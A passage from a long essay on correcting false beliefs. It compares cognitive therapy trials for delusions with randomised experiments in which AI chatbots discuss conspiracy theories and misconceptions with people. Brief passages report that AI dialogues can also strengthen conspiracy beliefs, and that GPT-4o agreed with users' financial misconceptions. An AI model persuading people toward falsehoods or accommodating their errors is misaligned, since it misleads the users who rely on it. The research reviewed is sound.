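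Theory B serves the same purpose as the alternative explanation in a good refutation. For the user with the letter, Theory B could be that the nephew's autism began before birth and became visible only around the age of vaccination. An assistant could ask what each theory predicts about autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children. But it would mislead the user if it presented the theories as equally well supported.

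### Revising the old belief or building a rival

One explanation of why guided discovery works is disconfirmation: the patient meets evidence that doesn't fit the belief and revises it. If Theory A and Theory B are the only possibilities, probability theory gives the size of the revision:

odds of A after the test = odds of A before × (chance of the result if A is true ÷ chance of the result if B is true)

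Before her test, Ruth put the probability of a tumour at 70 percent, or odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33. If milder headaches on the days without searching had a 0.2 chance of occurring with a tumour and a 0.8 chance if worry was the cause, the new odds would be 2.33 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.58. That is a probability of about 37 percent, close to the 40 percent she gave.

The formula also shows how a belief can survive years of apparently contrary experience. A man who thinks strangers want to attack him comes home unharmed every day and attributes this to avoiding eye contact and planning his escape. He thinks he is just as likely to get home safely if strangers are dangerous as if they are harmless, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and his belief doesn't change.

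*Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy* (Freeman, Lister and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested this idea with 30 people who had persecutory delusions (false beliefs that others intend to harm them). All spent 30 minutes in simulated crowded trains and lifts. The researchers encouraged one randomly chosen group to drop their defences, for example by looking at the other passengers. This group's delusions and distress in real situations fell much more than those of the group that only entered the same scenes. Both groups faced what they feared, so facing it can't explain the difference.

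In other treatments it is harder to tell whether disconfirmation changed a belief. Exposure therapists have patients stay in contact with something they fear until the anxiety subsides, a process that *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders* calls habituation. According to *CBT for OCD habituation or cognitive shift*, exposure in its purest form doesn't require the therapist to ask what the patient believes or has learned, whereas behavioural experiments like Ruth's are designed to test beliefs. But someone who touches a dirty door handle and doesn't fall ill could be getting used to the fear, learning that the handle is harmless, or both.

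Salkovskis and colleagues warn that a treatment's success is not evidence for the theory behind it. They think failure can be more informative. If a treatment changes the supposed cause of a problem and the problem remains, the theory is probably wrong.

In 2006, the psychologist Chris Brewin proposed a different mechanism, called retrieval competition, in which therapy leaves the old belief in memory and builds an alternative that competes with it. When Ruth has a headache, she might think either that headaches mean tumours or that hers get worse when she worries, and she feels better if the second thought comes to mind more easily. Therapy helps by making the alternative memorable and giving her practice in recalling it. The idea resembles the memory explanation of the continued influence effect.

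Both accounts predict that Ruth's rating will be low on the day therapy ends, but they differ over what happens afterwards. Suppose her rating has fallen to 10 percent in the therapist's office. If she has revised the belief, her rating should stay near 10 percent elsewhere unless she gets new evidence. If two memories are competing, it could jump in the hospital where a friend died of a tumour, then fall again once she remembers her test. Researchers could ask recovered patients for ratings both in the therapist's office and in places that remind them of their fear, and have a randomly chosen half rehearse the alternative beforehand. If rehearsal helped patients who could already recite all the evidence, that would favour retrieval competition. A relapse alone would prove little, since a revised belief can change again.

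A third account, reconsolidation, holds that a memory can be altered for a short time after it is recalled. *The effects of cognitive reappraisal following retrieval-procedures designed to destabilize alcohol memories* describes an experiment with heavy drinkers based on this idea. Participants recalled memories of drinking, spent about ten minutes on unrelated tasks, and then argued against their own beliefs about alcohol. The researchers included the pause because arguing while the memory was still in mind might have produced new learning instead of changing the old memory. Reconsolidation would gain support if people who recall the memory first change more lastingly than people who only argue. In *Reconsolidation versus retrieval competition*, Brewin (2015) considers it premature to explain psychotherapy in general this way and finds retrieval competition more plausible.

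If Brewin is right, one good conversation with an assistant may not be enough, and the user with the letter may need to go over the new explanation again before the clinic appointment.

### Trials with people who have delusions

Delusions are the hardest test of these methods, because people hold them with great conviction despite contrary evidence. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)*, published in 2025, gives examples such as "People know what I'm thinking and want to kill me." Psychiatrists once discouraged talking to patients about such beliefs, but CBT for psychosis involves discussing them at length.

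On average, cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) has a small benefit for delusions. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, pooled trials that measured delusions. At the end of treatment, CBT was better than usual care by *d* = 0.27 in 13 trials. In eight trials that compared it with another active treatment, the advantage was 0.16 and not statistically significant. Laws (2016), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, points out that four unfavourable trials seemed to be missing from the first comparison, and that allowing for them almost halved the effect. The long-term results need particular care because Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2019), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the follow-up comparison with usual care after finding they had entered one study's result wrongly.

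Metacognitive training works less directly. Trainers teach patients about habits of thought common in psychosis, such as jumping to conclusions and overconfidence, instead of discussing the delusion (*Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis*). *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a 2025 review of earlier meta-analyses, reports an effect of *g* = 0.47 on positive symptoms. That is larger than the figure for CBT, but positive symptoms include hallucinations as well as delusions, and the two estimates come from different trials with different comparison groups, so they don't show that teaching patients about these habits works better than examining the delusion itself.

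The most encouraging result comes from the Feeling Safe Programme, which tries to build up a patient's belief in being safe. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, tested it with 130 patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60 percent conviction. Patients chose from modules on sleep, worry, self-confidence, voices, reasoning and feeling safe. Only one patient completed the reasoning module, while 88 percent completed the module on feeling safe, in which they went into situations they feared without their usual precautions.

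The therapist therefore doesn't have to argue that the neighbours are harmless. Feeling Safe resembles redirection in this respect, because it turns the patient's attention to the experience of being safe. But that experience bears directly on the delusion, so the method is closer to the "foreclosing" explanations of how cells destroy foreign DNA than to an article about the benefits of genetically modified crops.

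Patients in the comparison group received befriending from the same nine psychologists. Befriending was friendly, supportive conversation, mostly about everyday topics, though patients could also talk about their fears.

| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction at six months | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction at twelve months | 50% | 59% |
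| Patients with conviction below 50% at six months | 51% | 35% |

By the end of treatment, Feeling Safe had lowered conviction 10.7 points more than befriending, after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). The differences in the last two rows of the table were not statistically significant.

Freeman and colleagues report a six-month effect of *d* = 0.86 and believe that the trial produced the largest effects yet seen for persistent delusions. Much of that size comes from their choice of standard deviation. They used the standard deviation of conviction at the start, which was only about 12 points because the trial excluded anyone with conviction below 60 percent. By six months it was about 32 points. Using that figure, as meta-analyses often do, gives *d* = 0.34, which is still better than the average for CBT against other active treatments but not exceptional. The Feeling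 Safe patients also received nearly five more hours of therapy on average, because many in the other group didn't want further befriending sessions.

The trial also measured whether patients came to feel safer. On 100-point scales, Feeling Safe lowered the belief "I feel vulnerable" by 12.7 points more than befriending did. It raised the belief "I generally feel safe around other people" by 6.5 points more, which was not significant. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the programme weakened the influence of threatening memories but did not sufficiently establish safe ones. This would be hard to explain by retrieval competition, in which a strong alternative belief holds back the old one. However, each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the trial can't show that feelings of vulnerability changed more than feelings of safety.

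### Who benefits, and whether the result repeats

In *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025) sorted 55 Feeling Safe patients into four groups, partly by how their conviction changed from session to session. Conviction fell from 91 to 17 percent in a group of nine patients who had very high conviction, but only from 98 to 91 percent in another group of 14. The researchers then used measures from the start of treatment to estimate which group each befriending patient would have joined. Fifteen matched the group whose conviction barely changed, and their conviction fell from 99 to 76 percent. Jenner and colleagues suggest that such patients may do better with befriending, perhaps as preparation for Feeling Safe.

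This comparison is biased towards befriending. The 14 Feeling Safe patients were in their group partly because the therapy had not worked for them. The 15 befriending patients were in theirs only because they had looked similar at the start, and the statistical model gave them an average probability of 56 percent of belonging in it. Some of them would probably have responded well to Feeling Safe. Combining the two groups with very high conviction largely removes this bias. With the groups combined, the published figures show that average conviction fell from 95 to 62 percent in 23 Feeling Safe patients and from 96 to 70 percent in 20 befriending patients. The samples are tiny, but these results give no reason to think that befriending is the better choice for patients who are extremely certain.

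Other comparisons with befriending have been less favourable to cognitive therapy. Freeman and colleagues found two earlier trials of CBT for psychosis against befriending, and neither showed a difference at the end of treatment. Sheffield, Sloan and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions*, randomly assigned 62 patients to eight weeks of either befriending or a cognitive therapy that Freeman's group had developed. Delusions became much less severe in both groups (*d* = 1.5 from start to finish), with no sign of a difference between the groups. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either treatment, and 12 patients had no final assessment. Eight weeks may also have been too short for cognitive therapy to show an advantage.

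### Disputing a thought or turning away from it

Of the treatments in these trials, befriending comes closest to pure redirection, since the therapist neither disputes the delusion nor offers evidence about it. Conviction still fell by 27 points with befriending in the Feeling Safe trial. The trial had no untreated group, so the whole fall can't be attributed to befriending. People who join a study when their conviction is high tend to score lower later even without treatment.

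The 2023 virtual-reality trial compared testing a belief with turning attention away from it. Eighty patients with persecutory delusions had four sessions of one or the other. One group tested their fears in a virtual shopping centre, where a virtual coach encouraged them to drop their defences. The other group relaxed on a virtual beach or in a forest and practised letting thoughts float by and shifting attention from negative thoughts to their surroundings. Conviction fell from 78 to 52 percent in the first group and from 79 to 57 percent in the second. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with plausible values ranging from 13 points in favour of testing to 8 points in favour of relaxation.

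Belief in being safe rose by about 18 points across the two groups, even though only one group had tested whether its members were safe. Freeman and colleagues had expected the treatments to work through different mechanisms and called the result surprising. They suggested that four sessions may have been too few, or that both groups improved because they expected to. This trial also lacked an untreated group.

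Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, compared 47 patients who were offered up to 25 sessions of therapy with 47 who were still waiting for treatment. The therapists worked on emotions and self-image instead of examining the delusions. The treated patients worried less, slept better and had higher self-esteem. Their delusions improved by *d* = 0.45 more than those of the waiting group, but the confidence interval ran from 1.26 better to 0.36 worse, so the difference could easily have been chance.

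By Salkovskis and colleagues' reasoning, changing worry and sleep without changing the delusion would count against the theory that worry and poor sleep keep delusions going. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, though, patients became less preoccupied with their delusions while their conviction did not improve significantly. A therapist or an AI assistant could help someone think about a false belief less often without making them less sure of it.

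Outside psychosis, the best-known attempt to separate the effects of cognitive therapy's parts is Neil Jacobson and colleagues' 1996 trial with 150 depressed outpatients. One group only planned and carried out rewarding activities, another also learned to challenge their automatic negative thoughts, and a third received the full therapy, including work on deeper beliefs. The full therapy was no more effective than either shorter version, and the activities alone changed negative thinking just as much. People can apparently revise a belief like "nothing I do is worth doing" through rewarding activities, without debating it. However, that belief is about their own lives, and they could see the contrary evidence for themselves.

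Researchers have less evidence on accepting a delusional thought, which means noticing it without arguing with it or acting on it. Freeman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that mindfulness and acceptance might slightly reduce positive symptoms. *A definitive randomised controlled trial of a group mindfulness-based psychological therapy* describes a larger trial with 144 patients, but it compared the therapy with usual care, so it can't establish whether acceptance works better than disputing the thought.

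### How far the results apply to ordinary misconceptions

The Feeling Safe patients had an average of 19 sessions, or about 20 hours of therapy, with texts and phone calls in between, while a user may talk to an assistant for only ten minutes. *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Isham and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs less contact with staff, but it still takes six months and includes support from a mental health professional.

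Patients also have a strong reason to want their belief to be false. According to the Feeling Safer protocol, half of those with persistent persecutory delusions have wellbeing in the lowest 2.5 percent of the population. Ruth would be delighted to learn that she has no tumour. The user with the letter may not be relieved to learn that the vaccine was harmless, because they would lose their explanation for what happened to the boy and might have to admit to relatives that they were wrong. Someone who gives up a political conspiracy theory may lose friends.

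The relationship with the therapist probably matters too. Patients who received befriending improved while seeing the same psychologists every week, and in the virtual-reality trial, patients who expected more from their treatment ended with somewhat lower conviction (a correlation of −0.28). An assistant can be patient and attentive, but a user who came for help with a letter hasn't agreed to work on a belief with it.

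A clinical delusion also differs from a medical or political misconception. It is usually about the patient personally, few people share it, and it occurs as part of an illness. About 96 percent of patients in the Feeling Safe trial were taking antipsychotic medication. The user with the letter has no illness to treat, learned the claim partly from other people, and can find many who agree. Effect sizes from one setting therefore can't predict results in the other.

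Perhaps the greatest difficulty for guided discovery is that personal experience often can't settle claims about medicine or politics. A man who fears his neighbours can test that fear by walking past their door. The user with the letter could count how many of the vaccinated children they know are autistic, and if they think the vaccine is 90 percent likely to make a child autistic, the count should make them reconsider. But they might decide that it harms only one child in 200. Among 20 vaccinated children, there would be about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harm, compared with 100 percent if the vaccine is safe, so finding no harm would hardly change the odds. An assistant can ask what the user would expect to see if the vaccine were harmless, but answering will require studies of far more children than anyone could know.

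## What experiments with AI dialogues show about facts, questions and rapport

An AI assistant can discuss 31 vaccine studies whenever a user asks. Few doctors or therapists could do this from memory, and fewer would have the time. Since 2024, researchers have run randomised trials in which an AI talks with people about a false belief they already hold. Several varied the AI's instructions so that some participants received evidence while others received sympathy, questions or a flat denial.

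### The first trial and its correction

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it 50 or higher. They gave the AI each person's reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" that person to give up the theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated instead.

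Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Two months later, belief had not noticeably recovered. The dialogues also weakened beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election (by 10.6 points) and about the COVID-19 pandemic (by 11.8 points). The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

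The published effect sizes of *d* = 1.15 and 0.79 look too large, as in the Feeling Safe trial, because the researchers had excluded everyone below the midpoint. In a later experiment of the same design, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing by the larger figure gives effects of about 0.7 and 0.5, which are still bigger than those of most corrections.

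In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the trial, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (2026) reports that the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described them, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told *Science* that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), Costello said that no finding would change, and Nyhan, whose 2010 experiment made the backfire effect famous, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

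*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, an archive released in September 2026, contains corrected data. The screened samples are now 748 and 1,346 people, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original article reported 2,190 participants. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the reduction remained two months later. The archive refers to replacement supplementary materials for the article but records no decision by *Science*. Later trials with new participants have found effects of similar size, so the main result no longer depends on the data that needed correcting.

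### Removing one ingredient at a time

The dialogues combined evidence, personal attention, a patient tone, long replies and a speaker with no obvious political side, any of which might change someone's mind. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which of these mattered. In their first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory each had one of eight versions of the dialogue.

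| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Asked for the first rating before participants described their evidence | 10.3 |
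| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the dialogue without evidence was clearly less effective than the original. Of the people who had it, 6 percent went from believing to disbelieving, compared with 17 percent of those who had the original. Calling the conversation a debate did no visible harm, which is some evidence that open disagreement doesn't make people stop listening. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so it could easily have missed a debate making the dialogue a third less effective.

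The AI without evidence still had to say that the theory was false. It told more stories, used more metaphors and appealed more to empathy and to the harm that conspiracy theories do, while building about as much rapport as the original. It might have written to the user with the letter: "I can hear how much you love your nephew. But the vaccine didn't cause his autism. Blaming it is like blaming the rooster for the sunrise, and other children could get hurt." Contradicting the theory warmly but without evidence had a small effect. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* called the effect null, but the newer figure of 3.8 points is statistically different from zero. The experiment did not include an unrelated conversation for comparison, and the effect might have been smaller against one.

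A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, compared a full dialogue with a single message tailored to the person's reasons and a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The single message therefore reduced belief by about four-fifths as much as the dialogue. Altay and colleagues had earlier found something similar with genetically modified food, where a chatbot that presented arguments for its safety did no better than a plain list of the arguments.

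However, the people who received a single message had already written down what they believed and why. The user with the letter has done the same by describing the nephew, so an assistant could put its best evidence in its first reply. If a user says only "I know vaccines cause autism", the assistant would have to ask why they believe it before it could tailor its response.

The dialogue lowered belief even in some participants whose beliefs should have been hard to change. People who had heard many counterarguments before changed about as much as people who had not. In the quarter of participants whose friends and family most shared the theory, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat. People who thought the arguments they had heard from earlier opponents were weak changed less. They may have heard poor arguments in the past, or they may find every opposing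 argument weak.

Most participants became less sure of their belief but still held it. If a user was 90 percent sure that the vaccine caused the autism, and their confidence fell by the average amount seen in the second experiment, they would still be about 75 percent sure and might still send the letter.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, so we can't conclude that people respond only to accurate evidence.

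### Denying a claim and appealing to values

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues compared evidence with a bare denial in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group discussed it with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to reduce their belief. Another group read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. A control group chatted with the AI about working from home.

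The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the denial, so the denial lowered it by about 4 points more than the chat. That is close to the result for the dialogue without evidence, although the two experiments measured the change differently. The denial was also an accusation, so a courteous "that isn't true" might lower belief more.

Rabb and colleagues argue that politeness can't explain the dialogue's success because the denial had only a weak effect. If participants had lowered their ratings to please the researchers, they should also have done so after reading that their belief was dangerous. This makes politeness a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because people may feel more obliged to concede a point to a patient, well-informed partner than after a one-line rebuke.

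Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, worked with about 1,800 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. They wrote different instructions for three versions of the AI:

- **Denial.** Say clearly that the claim of fraud is false, but do not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoning.
- **Evidence.** Persuade the participants that their own claim of fraud is unsupported, starting from the reasons they gave.
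- **Values.** Do the same, but fit the arguments to a summary of the participant's values, without making it obvious that the AI has seen the summary.

The researchers compared these dialogues in two experiments. The second experiment replaced the values dialogue with a chat about cats and dogs. The table shows how much more each dialogue lowered belief, on scales from 0 to 100, than the comparison dialogue did.

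| Dialogue | Fraud changed the 2020 result | The participant's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, compared with denial | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Values, compared with denial | 2.0 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Evidence, compared with cats and dogs | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Denial, compared with cats and dogs | 3.3 | −0.1 (not significant) |

Evidence weakened the specific claim that a participant had put forward more than denial did. On the broader question of whether fraud decided the election, evidence did better than denial in the first experiment but slightly worse in the second. The comparison is confounded because GPT-4o produced the denials and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the evidence. All the effects are much smaller than the 10.6 points that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found for election fraud in 2024, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

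The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports no significant difference between the evidence and values dialogues. Their effects on the broader question differed by about half a point, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way, nearly as large as the effects. More importantly, in both kinds of dialogue the AI argued that the claim was unsupported. For example, someone who cared about loyalty to the courts might have read that judges Donald Trump had appointed rejected fraud cases, which is still evidence against fraud. The experiment therefore compared two ways of wording a refutation and can't show whether talking about a person's values works without one.

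In the first experiment, about 15 percent of participants who discussed evidence in a chat window dropped out, compared with 7 percent of those who received the denial there. In the second experiment, dropout rates were similar for the evidence dialogue (14 percent) and the one about pets (15 percent). Participants may have minded the length of the conversation more than the disagreement.

### Asking questions without supplying answers

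In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that offered no facts. In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is, without debating the belief itself. The chatbot asked participants why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discussed their reservations about it. Other participants reflected on either their reasons or their reservations without an AI.

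Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Belief also fell about as much in a fourth group, who reflected on their reservations about an ordinary belief, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection can weaken beliefs in general. If so, an assistant that only asks "How do you know?" might make the user doubt that measles is dangerous as readily as that vaccines cause autism.

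A simpler explanation is that the ratings would have fallen anyway, since the researchers chose people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10. No group skipped the reflection, so we don't know how much the ratings would have fallen without it. The researchers also excluded the most certain people, those who gave a 10. Even among the participants, those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere did not change.

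*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) included the missing comparison. Participants held common misconceptions about money, which they rated from −100 to 100. One group talked to an AI instructed to correct the misconception, and another talked to an AI instructed only to discuss it. A third group wrote out their reasons for the belief without an AI, and a fourth did an unrelated task. The researchers also counted how many participants became more convinced, meaning they moved at least 5 points further in the direction of their original belief.

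| Condition | Average change compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| AI corrected the misconception | −49.1 | about 8% |
| AI discussed the misconception | +2.4 (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Participants wrote out their reasons | +0.8 (not significant) | about 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

This scale is 200 points wide, so the effect of correction equals about 25 points on the scale Costello and colleagues used. Ross and colleagues expected financial misconceptions to be easier to correct than conspiracy theories because the misconceptions come more from faulty reasoning than from identity or distrust.

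After an unrelated task, 10.8 percent of participants became more convinced, which shows how much ratings drift by chance, as in the Marmite example. After open discussion with the AI, that share was 17 percentage points higher. The average hardly moved, so others must have become less convinced, and the discussion seems to have pushed people in both directions. Miller's theory of sustain talk could explain part of this. The result doesn't count against motivational interviewing, because the AI had no instructions to draw out change talk.

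GPT-4o's own errors about the misconceptions probably made the results worse. When Ross and colleagues asked it about them directly, its average answer agreed with several, and its answers varied between attempts. It may therefore have told some participants in the open discussion that they were right. That would be accommodation, so the open discussion is a poor test of skilled questioning by an assistant that correctly identifies the claim as false.

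Ross and colleagues conclude that an AI must intend to correct a misconception. *Just the Facts* suggests that intention matters less than content, since an AI instructed to inform people was as effective as one instructed to persuade them. In both trials, the dialogues that worked gave people reasons why the claim was wrong.

Manner did matter in one respect, the complexity of the AI's replies. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues matched this complexity to how much participants said they knew about finance. Matched replies lowered belief by 54 points, while replies pitched well below a participant's level lowered it by about half as much. Participants found the simpler replies less convincing and the AI less competent. Replies pitched too high did no detectable harm. An assistant that gives the user with the letter an explanation of how vaccines work that is suited to a child could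 therefore be much less persuasive, even if the explanation is correct.

No published trial appears to have tested a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing against a false belief. Neither the questioning chatbot in Meyer and colleagues' study nor the open discussion in Ross and colleagues' followed the ask-offer-ask sequence.

### Why these trials do not test bypassing

Bypassing supplies facts without denying the false claim. The AI that tried to persuade without facts did almost the opposite by denying the theory, so its failure does not show that redirection fails.

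The trials also mainly measured belief in the disputed claim, whereas bypassing was better at changing attitudes than beliefs in the experiments on genetically modified food. In Rabb and colleagues' study, refutation changed beliefs much more than attitudes. The dialogue lowered belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories by 13.1 points but had no significant effect on how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. An assistant that talked about something other than the conspiracy might have changed attitudes more or less than this.

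Two studies come closer to testing redirection by AI. In Calabrese, Xue and colleagues' trial on contraception, the chatbot that combined correction with bypassing did well, but that result is little evidence of what bypassing alone achieves against a belief someone has held for years.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot presented only factual information, framed around a particular value. When that value conflicted with participants' position on a policy, some became more committed to their position. This suggests that people can take even true information about something else as opposition. But a policy position isn't a false belief, and about one in nine of Ross and colleagues' participants became more convinced after doing something unrelated. Without a similar comparison, the increased commitment among some participants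 could be due to chance.

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people with an entrenched false belief to either an AI that refutes it or one that only bypasses it. Such a trial could recruit parents who believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism and have a child due for a dose. One group's AI would explain the evidence about autism, another's would talk only about the diseases the vaccine prevents, a third's would do both, and a fourth's would discuss something unrelated. The researchers would ask the parents about autism and the vaccine, then check vaccination records months later.

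The trial would need to be large. The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with about 350 people in each group, could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points between the dialogue and the single message. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people, or about 1,400 in each group.

### Who is speaking and how much anyone knows

People might defer to an AI because they think machines are neutral or know everything. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment that tested this. In it, 955 people discussed either a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI that argued against it using evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others a human expert, and varied whether the AI used a humanlike tone. Confidence in the belief fell in every group, with no significant differences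 between groups.

This supports the view that what the AI wrote mattered more than who participants thought had written it. But participants in this experiment thought the writer was either an AI or an expert. A relative or a stranger on social media who sent the same text might persuade fewer people.

Trust also made some difference. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect on belief. The dialogues still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. A user who thinks that AI companies protect drug companies is therefore a harder case but not a hopeless one. (Two of the three experiments were those of the 2024 trial, so the exact figures may change slightly with the corrected data.)

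An assistant has less information to draw on right after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after the attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job.

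An earlier abstract of the same study describes the experiment on the Trump shooting, which involved 789 people. Those who had a five-turn conversation with an AI believed the conspiracy theories less than those who discussed an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet (*d* = 0.38). An analysis of the language suggested the AI rebutted claims and also encouraged critical thinking and caution about what anyone could yet know. Two months later, after a second attempt to assassinate Trump, people who had talked to the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The newer version of the study describes this kind of carry-over as only suggestive.

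In these dialogues, questions and caution were useful in a way that they had not needed to be with the established theories. Nobody could refute the claim of an inside job by describing what had really happened, but an assistant could truthfully say that the claim lacked evidence. Decades of research are available on vaccines and autism, so an assistant that stressed uncertainty there would mislead the user about how much doubt remains.

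### Effects weeks and months later

Estimates vary on how long the dialogues' effects last. In the 2024 trial, belief did not detectably rise again over two months. This result held even when the researchers assumed that the 14 percent of participants who missed the follow-ups had returned to their original rating. Ross and colleagues found that their corrections still had an effect after ten days.

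Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after about five weeks, and 896 of the 1,224 replied. The researchers estimate that 49 percent of the dialogue's effect remained. Among those who had discussed their conspiracy theory, average belief had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen only to 70, so four-fifths of the change in that group remained. The estimate is lower largely because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime. Without a control group, the effect would have looked much more lasting than it was.

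The effects on attitudes are less certain. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the improvement lasted among people who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews. But a direct comparison with the control group at the follow-up showed no significant difference, perhaps because it included too few people.

In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents to a control group, government health materials or a three-minute conversation with an AI about vaccinating their child against HPV. The AI used either its default style or a more conversational one. After 45 days, neither style had raised parents' intention to vaccinate compared with the control group, while the health materials still had a modest effect. The chatbots promoted the vaccine instead of answering each parent's false beliefs, so the trial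 doesn't contradict the results on conspiracy theories. It does suggest that a more conversational style is not enough for a short conversation to change what people plan to do. In trials in China, however, chatbots increased vaccination against pneumococcal disease and testing for HIV.

Repeated corrections might also leave people worse at spotting misinformation on their own. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a persuasive AI, and then judged new items alone. They did 21 percent better with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had dropped by 15.3 percent.

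Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of dependence on the AI. Other explanations are possible, because the study had no comparison group that judged the same news for a month without AI. Participants may have grown bored, or the later items may have been harder. Each unaided session had only four entirely new items, so a few difficult pictures could lower the scores. Spotting an AI-generated photograph is also a different skill from judging a claim about vaccines.

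Still, the researchers reasonably worry that confident, ready-made answers give people little practice in checking things for themselves. People might be better prepared for the next picture if the AI asked them what looked wrong before giving its own answer, but the study did not test this.

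## When leaving a false claim uncontradicted misleads the user

A reply can lead someone to a better decision and still leave them with a false impression. Every sentence in the redirecting reply about measles was true. But the user with the letter had just told the assistant that the MMR vaccine caused the nephew's autism, and the assistant replied as if there were nothing to dispute.

The argument against silent redirection of this kind runs as follows:

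1. The user may take the assistant's silence as a sign that it accepts the claim.
2. The assistant has good reason to think the claim is false.
3. The user will rely on the claim when deciding what to do.
4. The silence therefore helps to create or maintain a false impression that matters to the user.
5. An honest assistant shouldn't do that without a strong reason, especially when one sentence would prevent it.

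The fourth step covers two false impressions. The user believed the vaccine was harmful before the conversation began, and the assistant's silence leaves that belief in place. The silence can also lead the user to think the assistant agrees with them.

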